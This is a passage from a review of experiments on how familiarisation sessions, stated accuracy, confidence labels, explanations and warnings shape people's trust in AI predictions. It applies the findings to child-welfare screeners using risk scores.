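Poor descriptions may explain part of the failure on exam questions. Stringham and colleagues tested whether participants could tell from the descriptions when to use the AI, without having to answer the questions themselves.

Twenty participants marked each of 20 exam questions "use AI", "do not use AI" or "uncertain". They then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and marked the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved. The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it.

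The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0009, Cohen's d = 0.88). These figures are consistent if d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, because 0.88 × √20 gives a t-value of 3.9. If so, d shows that the gains were consistent across people, but not that they were large.

The descriptions came from the 2023 study, so if people could use them successfully here, their poor quality cannot fully explain why the earlier lessons failed.

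However, no group took the test twice without being taught, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of seeing the questions again. Repetition alone probably did not help much, since participants were not told the answers to the test questions. But they had just learned the rules and would have known that the researchers wanted them to use them. The experiment also did not test whether people could apply the rules to new questions, because it used the same questions both times.

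The scoring is a bigger problem. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, so the right response was "uncertain". Nobody gave it before the lessons, when there were no descriptions to compare the questions with, but afterwards people gave it 63% of the time. If the overall scores include these questions, as the design suggests, they alone would raise the average by about 16 points (0.63 × 5/20), which is roughly the whole gain. A caption also indicates that the researchers marked responses against the lessons, not against whether GPT-3.5 got each question right. The study is therefore better evidence that people can follow rules than that they can predict GPT-3.5's errors.

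The results by subject show people applying the rules both well and badly:

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Accuracy rose in ten categories, including the questions that matched no description, and fell in the last four subjects shown here, none of which the descriptions mentioned. Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants mistook questions about moral scenarios for sociology, a subject they had learned the AI did well on. Participants expected the AI to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. A screener could make the same mistake by applying a rule such as "the model is reliable for school-age children" to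 a teenager who had left school.

The participants were also unusual. The researchers first tried online workers, but many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited doctoral students in language technology and the students' friends, whose questions they could answer directly. An agency could also answer its staff's questions in person, but it should not expect a written tutorial to work as well.

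### What chosen examples do to estimates of accuracy

Chosen examples can also mislead the screener about how accurate the model is. Random examples give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, but a session that a supervisor fills with errors makes the model look worse than it is. Suppose the screener expects the model to be right 70% of the time, as confidently as if she had already seen ten cases, and its true accuracy is 80%. After ten random cases with the typical two errors, her estimate should be 75%. If she sees ten chosen cases and takes them for a random sample, her estimate will be 60% if five are errors and 85% if all ten are correct, as in the tutorials on fake reviews.

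The supervisor can avoid this by telling her how the cases were chosen and giving her the model's overall accuracy separately, as the card in the 2023 experiments did.

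## What does a familiarisation session do to trust?

A familiarisation session can raise or lower a screener's trust in a model without making her better at judging when to believe it. To separate these effects, researchers have to vary what people see beforehand, then compare their trust with the accuracy of the predictions. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, the skin-lesion study in which 418 people each rated 15 predictions.

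### Five versions of the same introduction

The participants were UK residents, balanced by age, sex and region, who took part in October 2025. They all read about the promise and risks of AI in medicine, learned a standard checklist for spotting melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), and were told the system's overall accuracy. They also learned to read its display, which showed each photograph alongside a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training images, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

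The researchers then randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 84, which saw:

- no examples;
- two predictions that the model was confident about;
- two that it was unconfident about;
- one of each;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction, although the lesion is the same.

The researchers expected the last group, which learned about this limitation, to have the best-calibrated trust. Besides rating the 15 predictions, participants completed a 30-item trust questionnaire before and after the cases. The experiment measured trust but not reliance, because participants did not have to diagnose the lesions or decide whether to follow the model.

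The table gives each group's average on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column combines the trust and trustworthiness ratings, which were almost identical, and the last gives scores from the questionnaire after the 15 cases.

| Introduction | Trust in each prediction | Estimated accuracy | Trust questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 | 68 |
| Confident examples | 70 | 70 | 72 |
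| Unconfident examples | 71 | 73 | 74 |
| One of each | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| One of each, plus limitation | 73 | 75 | 75 |

Confident and unconfident examples had similar effects. By a rough calculation from the standard errors, confident examples could have raised trust in the predictions by at most 3 or 4 points more than unconfident ones did. One possible reason is that the examples differed in how confident the predictions were, not in whether they were correct, so participants who saw two unconfident predictions had not seen the model make a mistake.

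### Did disclosing a limitation matter?

The group that learned about the limitation had seen how easily the model's predictions can be disrupted, yet it trusted them about 6 points more than the group with no examples. Perhaps people appreciated the frankness, or perhaps any additional information made the system seem more familiar.

The experiment shows that examples and a disclosed limitation together raised trust slightly, but not that the disclosure was responsible. Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing the limitation was the only part of the onboarding that reliably affected the case-by-case ratings. However, the group told about the limitation had also seen two examples, which the group it was compared with had not. Its ratings differed by only 2 points from those of a group that saw one example of each kind but was not told about the limitation, a gap that chance could easily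 produce.

The researchers then adjusted for differences between participants, such as knowledge of AI and general readiness to trust technology. The gap in case-by-case trust between the limitation group and the no-example group shrank only from 6.3 to 5.7 points and remained statistically significant. The questionnaire gap shrank from 6.8 to 4.4 points and was no longer significant. The researchers attribute the questionnaire gap to differences that existed before the onboarding, and also suggest that such a questionnaire is less sensitive to onboarding than ratings of individual cases. However, the adjusted gaps of 5.7 and 4.4 points are too close, given their margins of error, to show that the onboarding affected one measure and not the other.

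There is better evidence that the questionnaire partly measures a general attitude. Before hearing about the system, participants rated their readiness to trust technology on a five-point scale. Those who scored one point higher on this scale later scored 9 points higher on the questionnaire, but rated individual predictions only about 3 points higher. An agency that evaluates its onboarding with a general questionnaire may therefore be measuring its staff's existing attitudes more than the effect of the session.

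### More trust or more accurate trust?

To measure calibration, the researchers compared participants' ratings with six benchmarks. These included the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the 15 cases, its precision (the share of its melanoma warnings that were correct) and its recall (the share of melanomas it detected). The limitation group and the no-example group differed in how well their trust matched three of the six benchmarks, and in how well their accuracy estimates matched four.

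A general rise in trust can produce such differences even if a group has learned nothing about which predictions to believe. If one group's ratings average 67 and another's average 73, the second group is better calibrated against a benchmark of 80 (a gap of 7 points instead of 13) but worse calibrated against a benchmark of 65 (a gap of 8 points instead of 2).

In all five groups, average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the model's accuracy on the cases participants had seen. The researchers warn that this match may be a coincidence. It also concerns only the average, so it is not evidence of discrimination.

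### Fifteen cases without answers

Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve as participants worked through the cases, but found no evidence that it did. This is unsurprising, because participants apparently never learned the true diagnoses. The paper describes no outcome feedback, and the researchers write that the correct labels were known "only for us". Few lay people can diagnose melanoma from a photograph, so participants had little chance of discovering the model's mistakes. At most they could notice conflicting signals, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11. In the experiment with coloured dots, by contrast, people found out immediately whether the system was right, and they improved over 50 trials. The skin-lesion result is therefore weak evidence about sessions that include outcomes.

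*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that when people know nothing about a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. A screener who sees ten past referrals without outcomes could also judge the model by how often it agrees with her, and so come to trust one that makes the same mistakes she does.

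The researchers could not test changes in calibration directly because their statistical models of it did not give stable estimates, so they reported only changes in the level of trust. Trust in the predictions fell by about 0.2 points per case, or 3 points over the whole task. When they added the five types of onboarding to the analysis, this decline was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that experience did not explain it. But the estimate was still 0.2 points per case. The second analysis estimated a separate trend for each group, so the figure they tested came from the limitation group alone and was less precise. A small decline across all groups remains plausible, though nobody knows whether it made trust more accurate. The average questionnaire score hardly changed, from 3.93 out of 5 before the cases to 3.89 after them.

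Another weakness of the comparison with "no examples" is that participants in every group could browse sample predictions at the end of the instructions to practise with the display. They did so a median of 13 times, so many people in the no-example group had seen about a dozen predictions before the task began. The experiment therefore tested whether two explained examples add anything to about a dozen unexplained ones. Comparing a familiarisation session with no session would have required a group that saw no predictions before the task.

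### How much did the cases themselves matter?

The researchers prepared five sets of 15 cases and gave each participant one set, with the cases in random order. Each set included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one, an unconfident one and some with conflicting signals. The researchers chose the other nine cases largely at random. Every set contained at least one false alarm and one missed melanoma, so the model was right on at most 13 of the 15 cases.

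The set that participants saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust and 30.6% of the variation in their miscalibration, the latter averaged across the six benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality between the sets.

But some of the increase comes from how they calculated miscalibration. They compared each rating with a benchmark, and most of the benchmarks differed from set to set. Suppose the model is right on 11 of 15 cases in set A (73%) and on 8 of 15 in set B (53%), and participants don't notice the difference. In both sets, their ratings average 75, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The set then explains none of the variation in trust. But if miscalibration is the rating minus the model's accuracy, it averages 2 points in set A and 22 in set B. Each set is 10 points from the overall average, so:

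share explained by the set = 10² / (10² + 12²) = 41%

If participants had tracked the model's accuracy perfectly, their ratings would have been 20 points lower in set B. The average gap would then have been the same in both sets, and the set would have explained none of the variation in miscalibration. The figure of 30.6% is therefore poor evidence that people noticed how good the predictions were, and may partly reflect their failure to notice.

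The 6.4% figure is more informative because it concerns the ratings themselves. It suggests that the cases people see affect their trust, though participants may have been reacting to the displayed scores without knowing which predictions were wrong. The type of onboarding explained a further 5.4%, nearly as much. The paper's conclusion that the cases mattered substantially more than the onboarding therefore depends mainly on the miscalibration figures, where the onboarding added only 3.2%.

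### Telling people how accurate the model is

A supervisor could instead tell the screener how often the model is right. A figure of 80% from a test on 500 cases has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, far more precise than any estimate she could make from 15 examples. The figure takes a few seconds to read and does not depend on her memory or on which cases she happens to see.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how people combine a model's stated accuracy with their own experience of the model. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers in the United States predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Some workers had no information about the model's accuracy, while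 others read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of earlier cases. All of them saw the same model predictions.

Participants worked through 20 cases, saw a screen showing their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%, and then worked through 20 more. They never found out whether any individual prediction was right, so the "observed" accuracy was a second stated figure, this one about the cases they had just worked on.

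The model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its answer when they disagreed with it. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback screen and 1.4% afterwards. These figures are based on squared differences, so the typical difference between groups fell by about half.

A perfect reasoner would have changed her mind much less. The stated figures came from a test on 500 people. If she thought those cases were comparable to her own, seeing 16 right predictions out of 20 would move her estimate from 90% to 89.6%, or from 60% to 60.8%, so the gap between the two estimates would shrink by only about 4%. However, participants knew only that the test had been large, and they may have doubted that it applied to the cases in front of them. Such doubts are often justified when an agency buys a model tested somewhere else.

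In a second experiment by Yin and colleagues, with 757 people, those who saw the model get every case right followed it more often if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. When its observed accuracy was 55%, the stated figure made no measurable difference. Ignoring a claim of 90% makes sense in that case, because a model that accurate would almost never get only 11 out of 20 right. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The researchers warn that users may wrongly lose trust in a good model if it happens to do badly on the first few cases.

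The feedback screen also showed participants their own accuracy. Only 3.4% of participants in the first experiment had matched the model's accuracy. After seeing the feedback, people in every group followed the model more, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw 80%. An exploratory analysis suggests that they compared the model's observed accuracy with their own, rather than with its stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to make some predictions themselves before they use a model. A familiarisation session can include this if the outcomes of the cases are known.

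In a loan-prediction study by He and Buijsman, explaining a system's stated accuracy with familiar analogies was not enough for people to rely on it appropriately. He and Buijsman suspect that people relied on the system too little because they overestimated their own ability, which suggests that people also need to know how accurate they are themselves.

Professionals may respond less to a general statement about performance. In an experiment by Schulz and colleagues, trainee general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions with an AI system after reading that it performed well or badly. What they read did not affect how often they changed their diagnosis or how accurate they were, but those who read that the system performed well gained more confidence. The session in the skin-lesion study likewise affected how people felt without measurably improving their judgement.

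### Adding a confidence score

Unlike stated accuracy, which is the same for every case, a confidence score accompanies each prediction and so can help a screener decide which ones to believe. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people both kinds of information in a similar speed-dating experiment. They varied the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%) and its confidence scores (all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1). The table shows the effect of the higher value of each on the last 20 cases, in standard deviations.

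| Higher value of | Belief that predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what people did, though it varied over a wider range than stated accuracy. Higher confidence scores made people rate the predictions as more likely to be right, but did not make them follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants may have used the score as a starting point for their own rating, since both were numbers between 0 and 1.

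Each participant in that experiment saw either only high scores or only fairly low ones, so the experiment tested whether people trust a generally confident model more, not whether they can use confidence to tell one case from another.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), varied a simulated AI system's stated confidence from case to case. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the system's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The system was right on ten puzzles. In an earlier pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

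The researchers called a label calibrated if the system was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On the eight puzzles with calibrated labels, the system's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles with miscalibrated labels, where the system was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five puzzles had medium confidence.

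Every participant used the same system and saw both kinds of label, so these results do not compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one. Calibration is also a property of many predictions together. If a system is right on 90% of its high-confidence answers, as claimed, Fregosi and colleagues would still count the other 10% as miscalibrated. If the labels pointed the right way in nine cases out of ten and people responded as they did here, the expected gain would be about 18 points (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2).

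The experiment does show that people act on confidence labels. Fregosi and colleagues used an odds ratio to compare how often people gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one with how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice was labelled low-confidence and 0.46 when it was labelled high-confidence. They used a similar ratio for how often people kept a wrong answer when the system's was right. It was 5.96 with a low-confidence label and 0.53 with a high-confidence one, so people ignored a lot of good advice because it was labelled low-confidence.

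People followed the confidence labels even though they were almost useless overall, matching the advice's correctness for eight puzzles and not for seven. Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when its label was calibrated (2.21 out of 4, compared with 2.09). The researchers suggest that people may have sensed when confidence and correctness did not match. But the calibrated and miscalibrated labels appeared on different puzzles, which everyone solved in the same order, so differences in difficulty could explain this small gap and perhaps part of the difference in accuracy. Usefulness ratings varied more with the confidence level, averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

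Unlike past examples, a good confidence score gives the screener information about the referral in front of her, so she doesn't have to remember a similar case or work out a rule. But a well-calibrated risk prediction already contains this kind of information, so an additional score would have to provide different information, such as whether the referral is unlike those the model was trained on. If it is, a risk of 20% may itself be unreliable. The reliability score in the skin-lesion study served this purpose, but every group saw it, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. The screener would also have to learn how much weight to give such a score, as participants in the dots experiment did by practising with outcome feedback.

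## When does brief exposure leave people trusting too much or too little?

A short session can leave the screener trusting a model too much because she sees no errors. If the model is right 80% of the time, about one screener in nine would see no errors in ten random cases. She can also trust it too much after seeing errors, if early successes have already shaped her opinion or if explanations make her feel she understands the model better than she does. A few conspicuous mistakes can make her trust it too little.

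### Early successes

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested whether it matters if people see a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Students searched 30 cooking videos to check whether restaurant staff were following kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They used a search tool that recognised actions, objects and places. It was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples.

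Four of the rules drew on the tool's strengths and four on its weaknesses. About half the students started with the rules that drew on strengths, and the rest started with the others. Within each group, about half also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each result and the tool's confidence in what it had detected. The analysis covered 110 students.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first. Order explained about 6% of the variation in errors. The students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. The two groups did not differ measurably in how accurately they judged its weak points.

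Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led students to rely on the tool too much, while a bad one led them to rely on themselves. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred over-reliance from the students' errors and from a questionnaire about how much the students had used the explanations. Students who saw the tool's strengths first reached the harder rules at the end of a 20-minute task, so tiredness may have caused some of their errors. They also estimated the tool's strengths more accurately, but this could reflect general optimism, since an optimistic student would give a high estimate for carrots and be correct.

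The learning rule from the dots experiment does not readily explain why a first impression would last. Under that rule, beliefs change in proportion to surprise, which gives recent cases more influence than early ones. If an estimate moves by a fifth of each surprise, for example, the last of ten cases counts about seven times as much as the first. An early success canEXCEED that influence only if it changes how the person treats later cases. A screener who starts out impressed might check fewer predictions and so notice fewer errors. The students' activity logs do not clearly support this explanation, because the number of searches per rule did not depend on the order.

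Evidence also suggests that early errors matter more than later ones. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance, while later ones reduced it only temporarily. Nourani and colleagues recommend that training mostly show a system's strengths at first, with occasional errors and an explanation of why each happened, but they have not tested this sequence.

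### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explaining a model's risk predictions produces the same illusion. Participants played private lenders, who saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default. The model used seven facts about each applicant and was right on 83% of the cases held back for testing.

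The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the facts behind it:

predicted risk = average risk + sum of the contributions of each fact

The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points. If his credit history had added 20 points and everything else had added 3, his predicted risk would have been 48%. Red and blue shading showed which facts raised or lowered the prediction.

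Each explanation is correct for its own applicant, but the same fact can contribute a different amount for the next applicant, because its effect depends on the other facts. A lender who concludes that three dependants always lower the risk by 7 points has misunderstood the model.

Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. One group of 107 people worked alone online, and another 40 worked with a researcher present on a video call.

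| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five risk ranges the model would give an applicant, and two asked which of three applicants would get the highest or lowest risk. Someone guessing at random would average about 1.9 correct answers (6/5 + 2/3). The online participants averaged 2.7 and the supervised ones 2.9, so both groups had learned only a little.

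Seeing their test results lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but taking the test did not. The online participants' final ratings were lower than the ones they gave before they saw any explanations. In the supervised group, writing an explanation also lowered the ratings, perhaps because these participants spent longer on it (11 minutes on average, compared with 7).

Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped people predict the model. Two other experiments compared people who had seen explanations with people who had not. In the cooking-video study, students predicted whether the tool would match an image to a search. Both groups were right 60% of the time, but the students who had seen explanations were more confident.

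*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and guessed its answer to a related one. When they also saw the model's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to change a correct guess to a wrong one.

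The feeling of understanding may also increase trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding written explanations to visual ones raised people's perceived understanding and perceived trust. An agency that measured only these two ratings could conclude that its training had worked when people only felt they understood the model.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the case that would have changed the prediction. Explanations that gave a range of values improved people's performance on a test of understanding, compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value had no statistically significant effect.

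To find out whether the screener understands the model or only thinks she does, her supervisor can ask her to predict the scores of several new referrals, then show her the actual scores.

### How a few confident mistakes reduce trust

A betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues shows how quickly trust can fall. Participants bet up to 10 cents on each of 60 answers from a system, and the size of the bet measured their trust. They found out immediately whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts, so the system's stated confidence was the only useful clue to whether an answer was right. The system was normally right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong.

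After ten normal questions, some groups saw one to nine wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence. The system then went back to normal. Each group had 27 to 39 people, and the table shows what happened afterwards.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, questions 41–60 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, questions 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
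| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

A single mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets, though with only 27 people the experiment could have missed a small effect. Three mistakes lowered bets by an estimated 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents. More than five mistakes did not lower bets further, but people who saw seven or nine made worse judgements and earned less. Their judgement then partly recovered, but bets stayed low until the end.

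Some of this caution was reasonable. In the first ten questions, a typical participant would have seen only two or three right answers with a confidence of 70% or more. After five confident mistakes, such answers had been wrong about twice as often as right, and nobody told the participants that the mistakes were a temporary fault. But by question 60, they would have seen about 14 right answers with high confidence and still only five wrong ones. Their bets should have risen as this evidence built up, but in the group that saw five mistakes they did not.

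The loss of trust also spread to other kinds of question. In a version with both mathematics and trivia, the confident mistakes were all on one kind of question. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other.

Five correct answers given with very low confidence lowered participants' bets less than five confident mistakes did, but reduced their later earnings almost as much. Participants went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident mistakes and 5.2 after neither, so a small change in trust can come with a large loss in performance.

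### What decides which way trust moves

The surprise rule helps explain why some sessions raise trust and others lower it. If the screener expects the model to be right 80% of the time, and her learning rates are equal, one error cancels four right predictions. Her trust therefore rises if more than 80% of the predictions seem right to her, and falls if fewer do.

Someone new to a model judges it by the share of its predictions that seem right to her, so an error she doesn't notice raises her trust as much as a correct prediction does. Suppose the model makes two errors in ten cases. If she learns the outcomes, she sees that it is right 80% of the time. If she doesn't, and both errors look plausible, it seems right every time. She is therefore more likely to trust the model too much after a session without outcomes, unless she wrongly rejects many good predictions. After a session with outcomes,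 she may trust it too little if the supervisor included unusually many errors.

People's knowledge affects which errors they notice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI system's solutions to problems were right. Those who immediately knew the answer were most accurate when they saw no explanation, since they could check the solution themselves, while those who could not solve the problem did better with explanations. When a case involves a familiar kind of family, an experienced screener might similarly spot an error that a new colleague would miss.

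A loss of trust is harder to reverse if it makes people stop using the model. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Participants in the betting game had to judge every answer and always saw the result, which may be why their judgement partly recovered. A screener who stops looking at the scores gets no further evidence about them, so a bad first session could affect her work for much longer than it affected the participants' judgement.

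### Do practice failures and warnings help?

Letting people experience failures during training is one way to prevent too much trust. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who operated a simulated process-control system. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the others only heard that it might fail.

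Those who had experienced the misses learned to be wary when the aid gave no alarm, and later made fewer omission errors, in which a person fails to act because there was no alarm. They did not become warier of the aid's diagnoses, and made just as many commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

If this applies to risk predictions, a screener who sees several low scores for children who later came to harm would question low scores more, but not high ones. For her to question high scores too, her supervisor would also have to show her high scores for children who did not come to harm. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiment was small and its task was very different from hers.

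In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure. They found that failures had particularly strong effects. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, its term for the tendency to make both omission and commission errors with imperfect aids. Omission errors fell in the process-control experiment, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong, but the result for commission errors supports it.

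The cooking-video and betting experiments suggest that seeing a model fail during practice can also make people too sceptical of it. This is another reason to tell the screener how the practice cases were chosen.

Warning people about an AI system would be easier than familiarising them with it. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a warning on 131 people at Paderborn University and online. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types according to a hidden rule, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did their task alone, then again in another session with advice from a simulated AI system.

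Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the system was very good but might make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The other group also read that people can often spot the system's errors, that their intuition is a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system.

The warning did not help. Advice raised d′, which here measures how well people told the two types of picture apart, by 0.89 in the group without the warning and 0.85 in the group with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. This overall result does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the warning worsened performance.

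When the advice was right, d′ rose by about 1.5 without the warning and 1.4 with it, a small but statistically credible difference. When the advice was wrong, d′ fell by 0.68 without the warning and 0.64 with it, with no clear difference between the two. People who had read the warning therefore benefited slightly less from good advice and were not clearly better protected against bad advice. They accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for people who had not read the warning.

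The warning probably did not help people tell good advice from bad because it was general and did not identify which advice to doubt. Timing may matter too. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance, whereas participants in Peters and Scharlau's study got the warning only once, at the start.

### When the model changes

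Accurate trust can become out of date if the quality of the advice changes. Peters and Scharlau also tested this, without telling participants that the quality would change. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 pictures. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over the next 72, before returning to 90% for the last 72.

Performance followed the quality of the advice. In both groups, d′ started at 2.0, fell to 1.3 or 1.4 during the bad period, and returned to 2.0. People did no better afterwards than before, although the researchers had expected so many errors to teach them to recognise bad advice. Participants seem to have used the advice in much the same way throughout, whether it was good or bad.

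The paper is inconsistent about how participants' trust changed. According to its results and conclusion, self-reported trust fell and distrust rose, but only after accuracy had dropped below 75%, and neither had recovered by the end. According to its abstract, trust rose and distrust fell. The signs of the published estimates also fit the abstract, if the researchers coded the comparison as they describe. This inconsistency does not affect the performance results.

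The warning sign would be even weaker for the screener. She could go through a similar decline without knowing it, because the outcomes that would reveal it might take months to arrive.

Improving a model can also cause problems. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues described a trade-off between an updated model's performance and its compatibility with what users have learned. Suppose the screener's model is right on 80 of 100 referrals, but wrong on 15 of the 20 that concern families who have just moved. She has learned to ignore it for these families, and her own judgement is right on 14 of the 20. She accepts all its other predictions.

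The agency then installs a model that is right on 88 of 100 referrals. It does well on families who have just moved but makes more mistakes on the rest. The screener keeps her old habit:

| Correct decisions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Families who have just moved (20), screener decides | 14 | 14 |
| All other families (80), screener accepts the prediction | 75 | 70 |
| Total, screener and model together | 89 | 84 |
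| Model alone | 80 | 88 |

The new model gets eight more referrals right than the old one, but the screener makes five more mistakes with it. Applying what she learned about the old model now leaves her with four fewer correct decisions, because the new model is right on 18 of the 20 families who have just moved. Even if she ignored that lesson and accepted every prediction, she would get 88 right, one fewer than before the update. To do better, she would have to learn where the new model fails.

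An agency that updates its model should therefore repeat the familiarisation session. The most useful cases would be past referrals on which the old and new models disagree, because these show the screener which of her habits no longer work.

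## What do studies of real risk predictions show?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew every correct answer and could tell participants immediately whether a prediction was right. An agency that builds a familiarisation session from its own past referrals often cannot do this, because the predicted outcomes become known late and are usually rare, and the agency may learn them only for the cases it acted on.

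### Outcomes that nobody sees

The Colorado models discussed below predict whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years, so a low score takes that long to confirm. Removals are also rare. In one Colorado trial, the agency removed about 2% of the referred children during the study, so a session of ten random cases would probably contain no removals.

Missing outcomes cause more trouble than late or rare ones. An agency finds out whether a child is in danger mainly by investigating. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites 2018 figures showing that US agencies investigated 56% of referrals and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those investigations. For every 1,000 referrals, that is 94 confirmed cases, 466 investigations that confirmed nothing, and 440 referrals that nobody investigated.

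To see how this distorts learning, suppose that an agency receives 1,000 referrals and can investigate 300. The model puts 400 of them above the 25% threshold and 600 below it. The screeners mostly investigate high scores, but among both high and low scores they choose the families whose callers gave the most alarming accounts. Harm is therefore more common among the families they visit than among the rest:

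| | Referrals | Ended in harm | Investigated | Harm among those investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 400 | 120 (30%) | 240 | 96 (40%) |
| Low score | 600 | 30 (5%) | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 300 | 111 (37%) |

The model is right about 69% of all 1,000 referrals (120 high scores and 570 low ones), but only 47% of the 300 with known outcomes (96 high scores and 45 low ones). A screener who learned from these 300 cases would think the model worse than a coin toss. She would also believe that one in four low-scoring referrals involves harm, when the true figure is one in twenty. Seeing ten times as many investigated cases would only make her more certain of the wrong figures.

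She also gets one-sided feedback on her own overrides. She learns the result when she investigates a family with a low score, but she usually hears nothing more after closing a referral with a high score. She therefore does not find out that 24 of those 160 referrals ended in harm, and she could override high scores for years without learning whether she is good at it.

The agency could investigate a random tenth of the referrals that its screeners want to close. In this example, 70 extra visits would uncover about four cases of harm, each representing ten among all the referrals screeners want to close, but most of the visits would disturb families without benefiting them. Hospital records are a less intrusive source because they exist whether or not the agency investigated.

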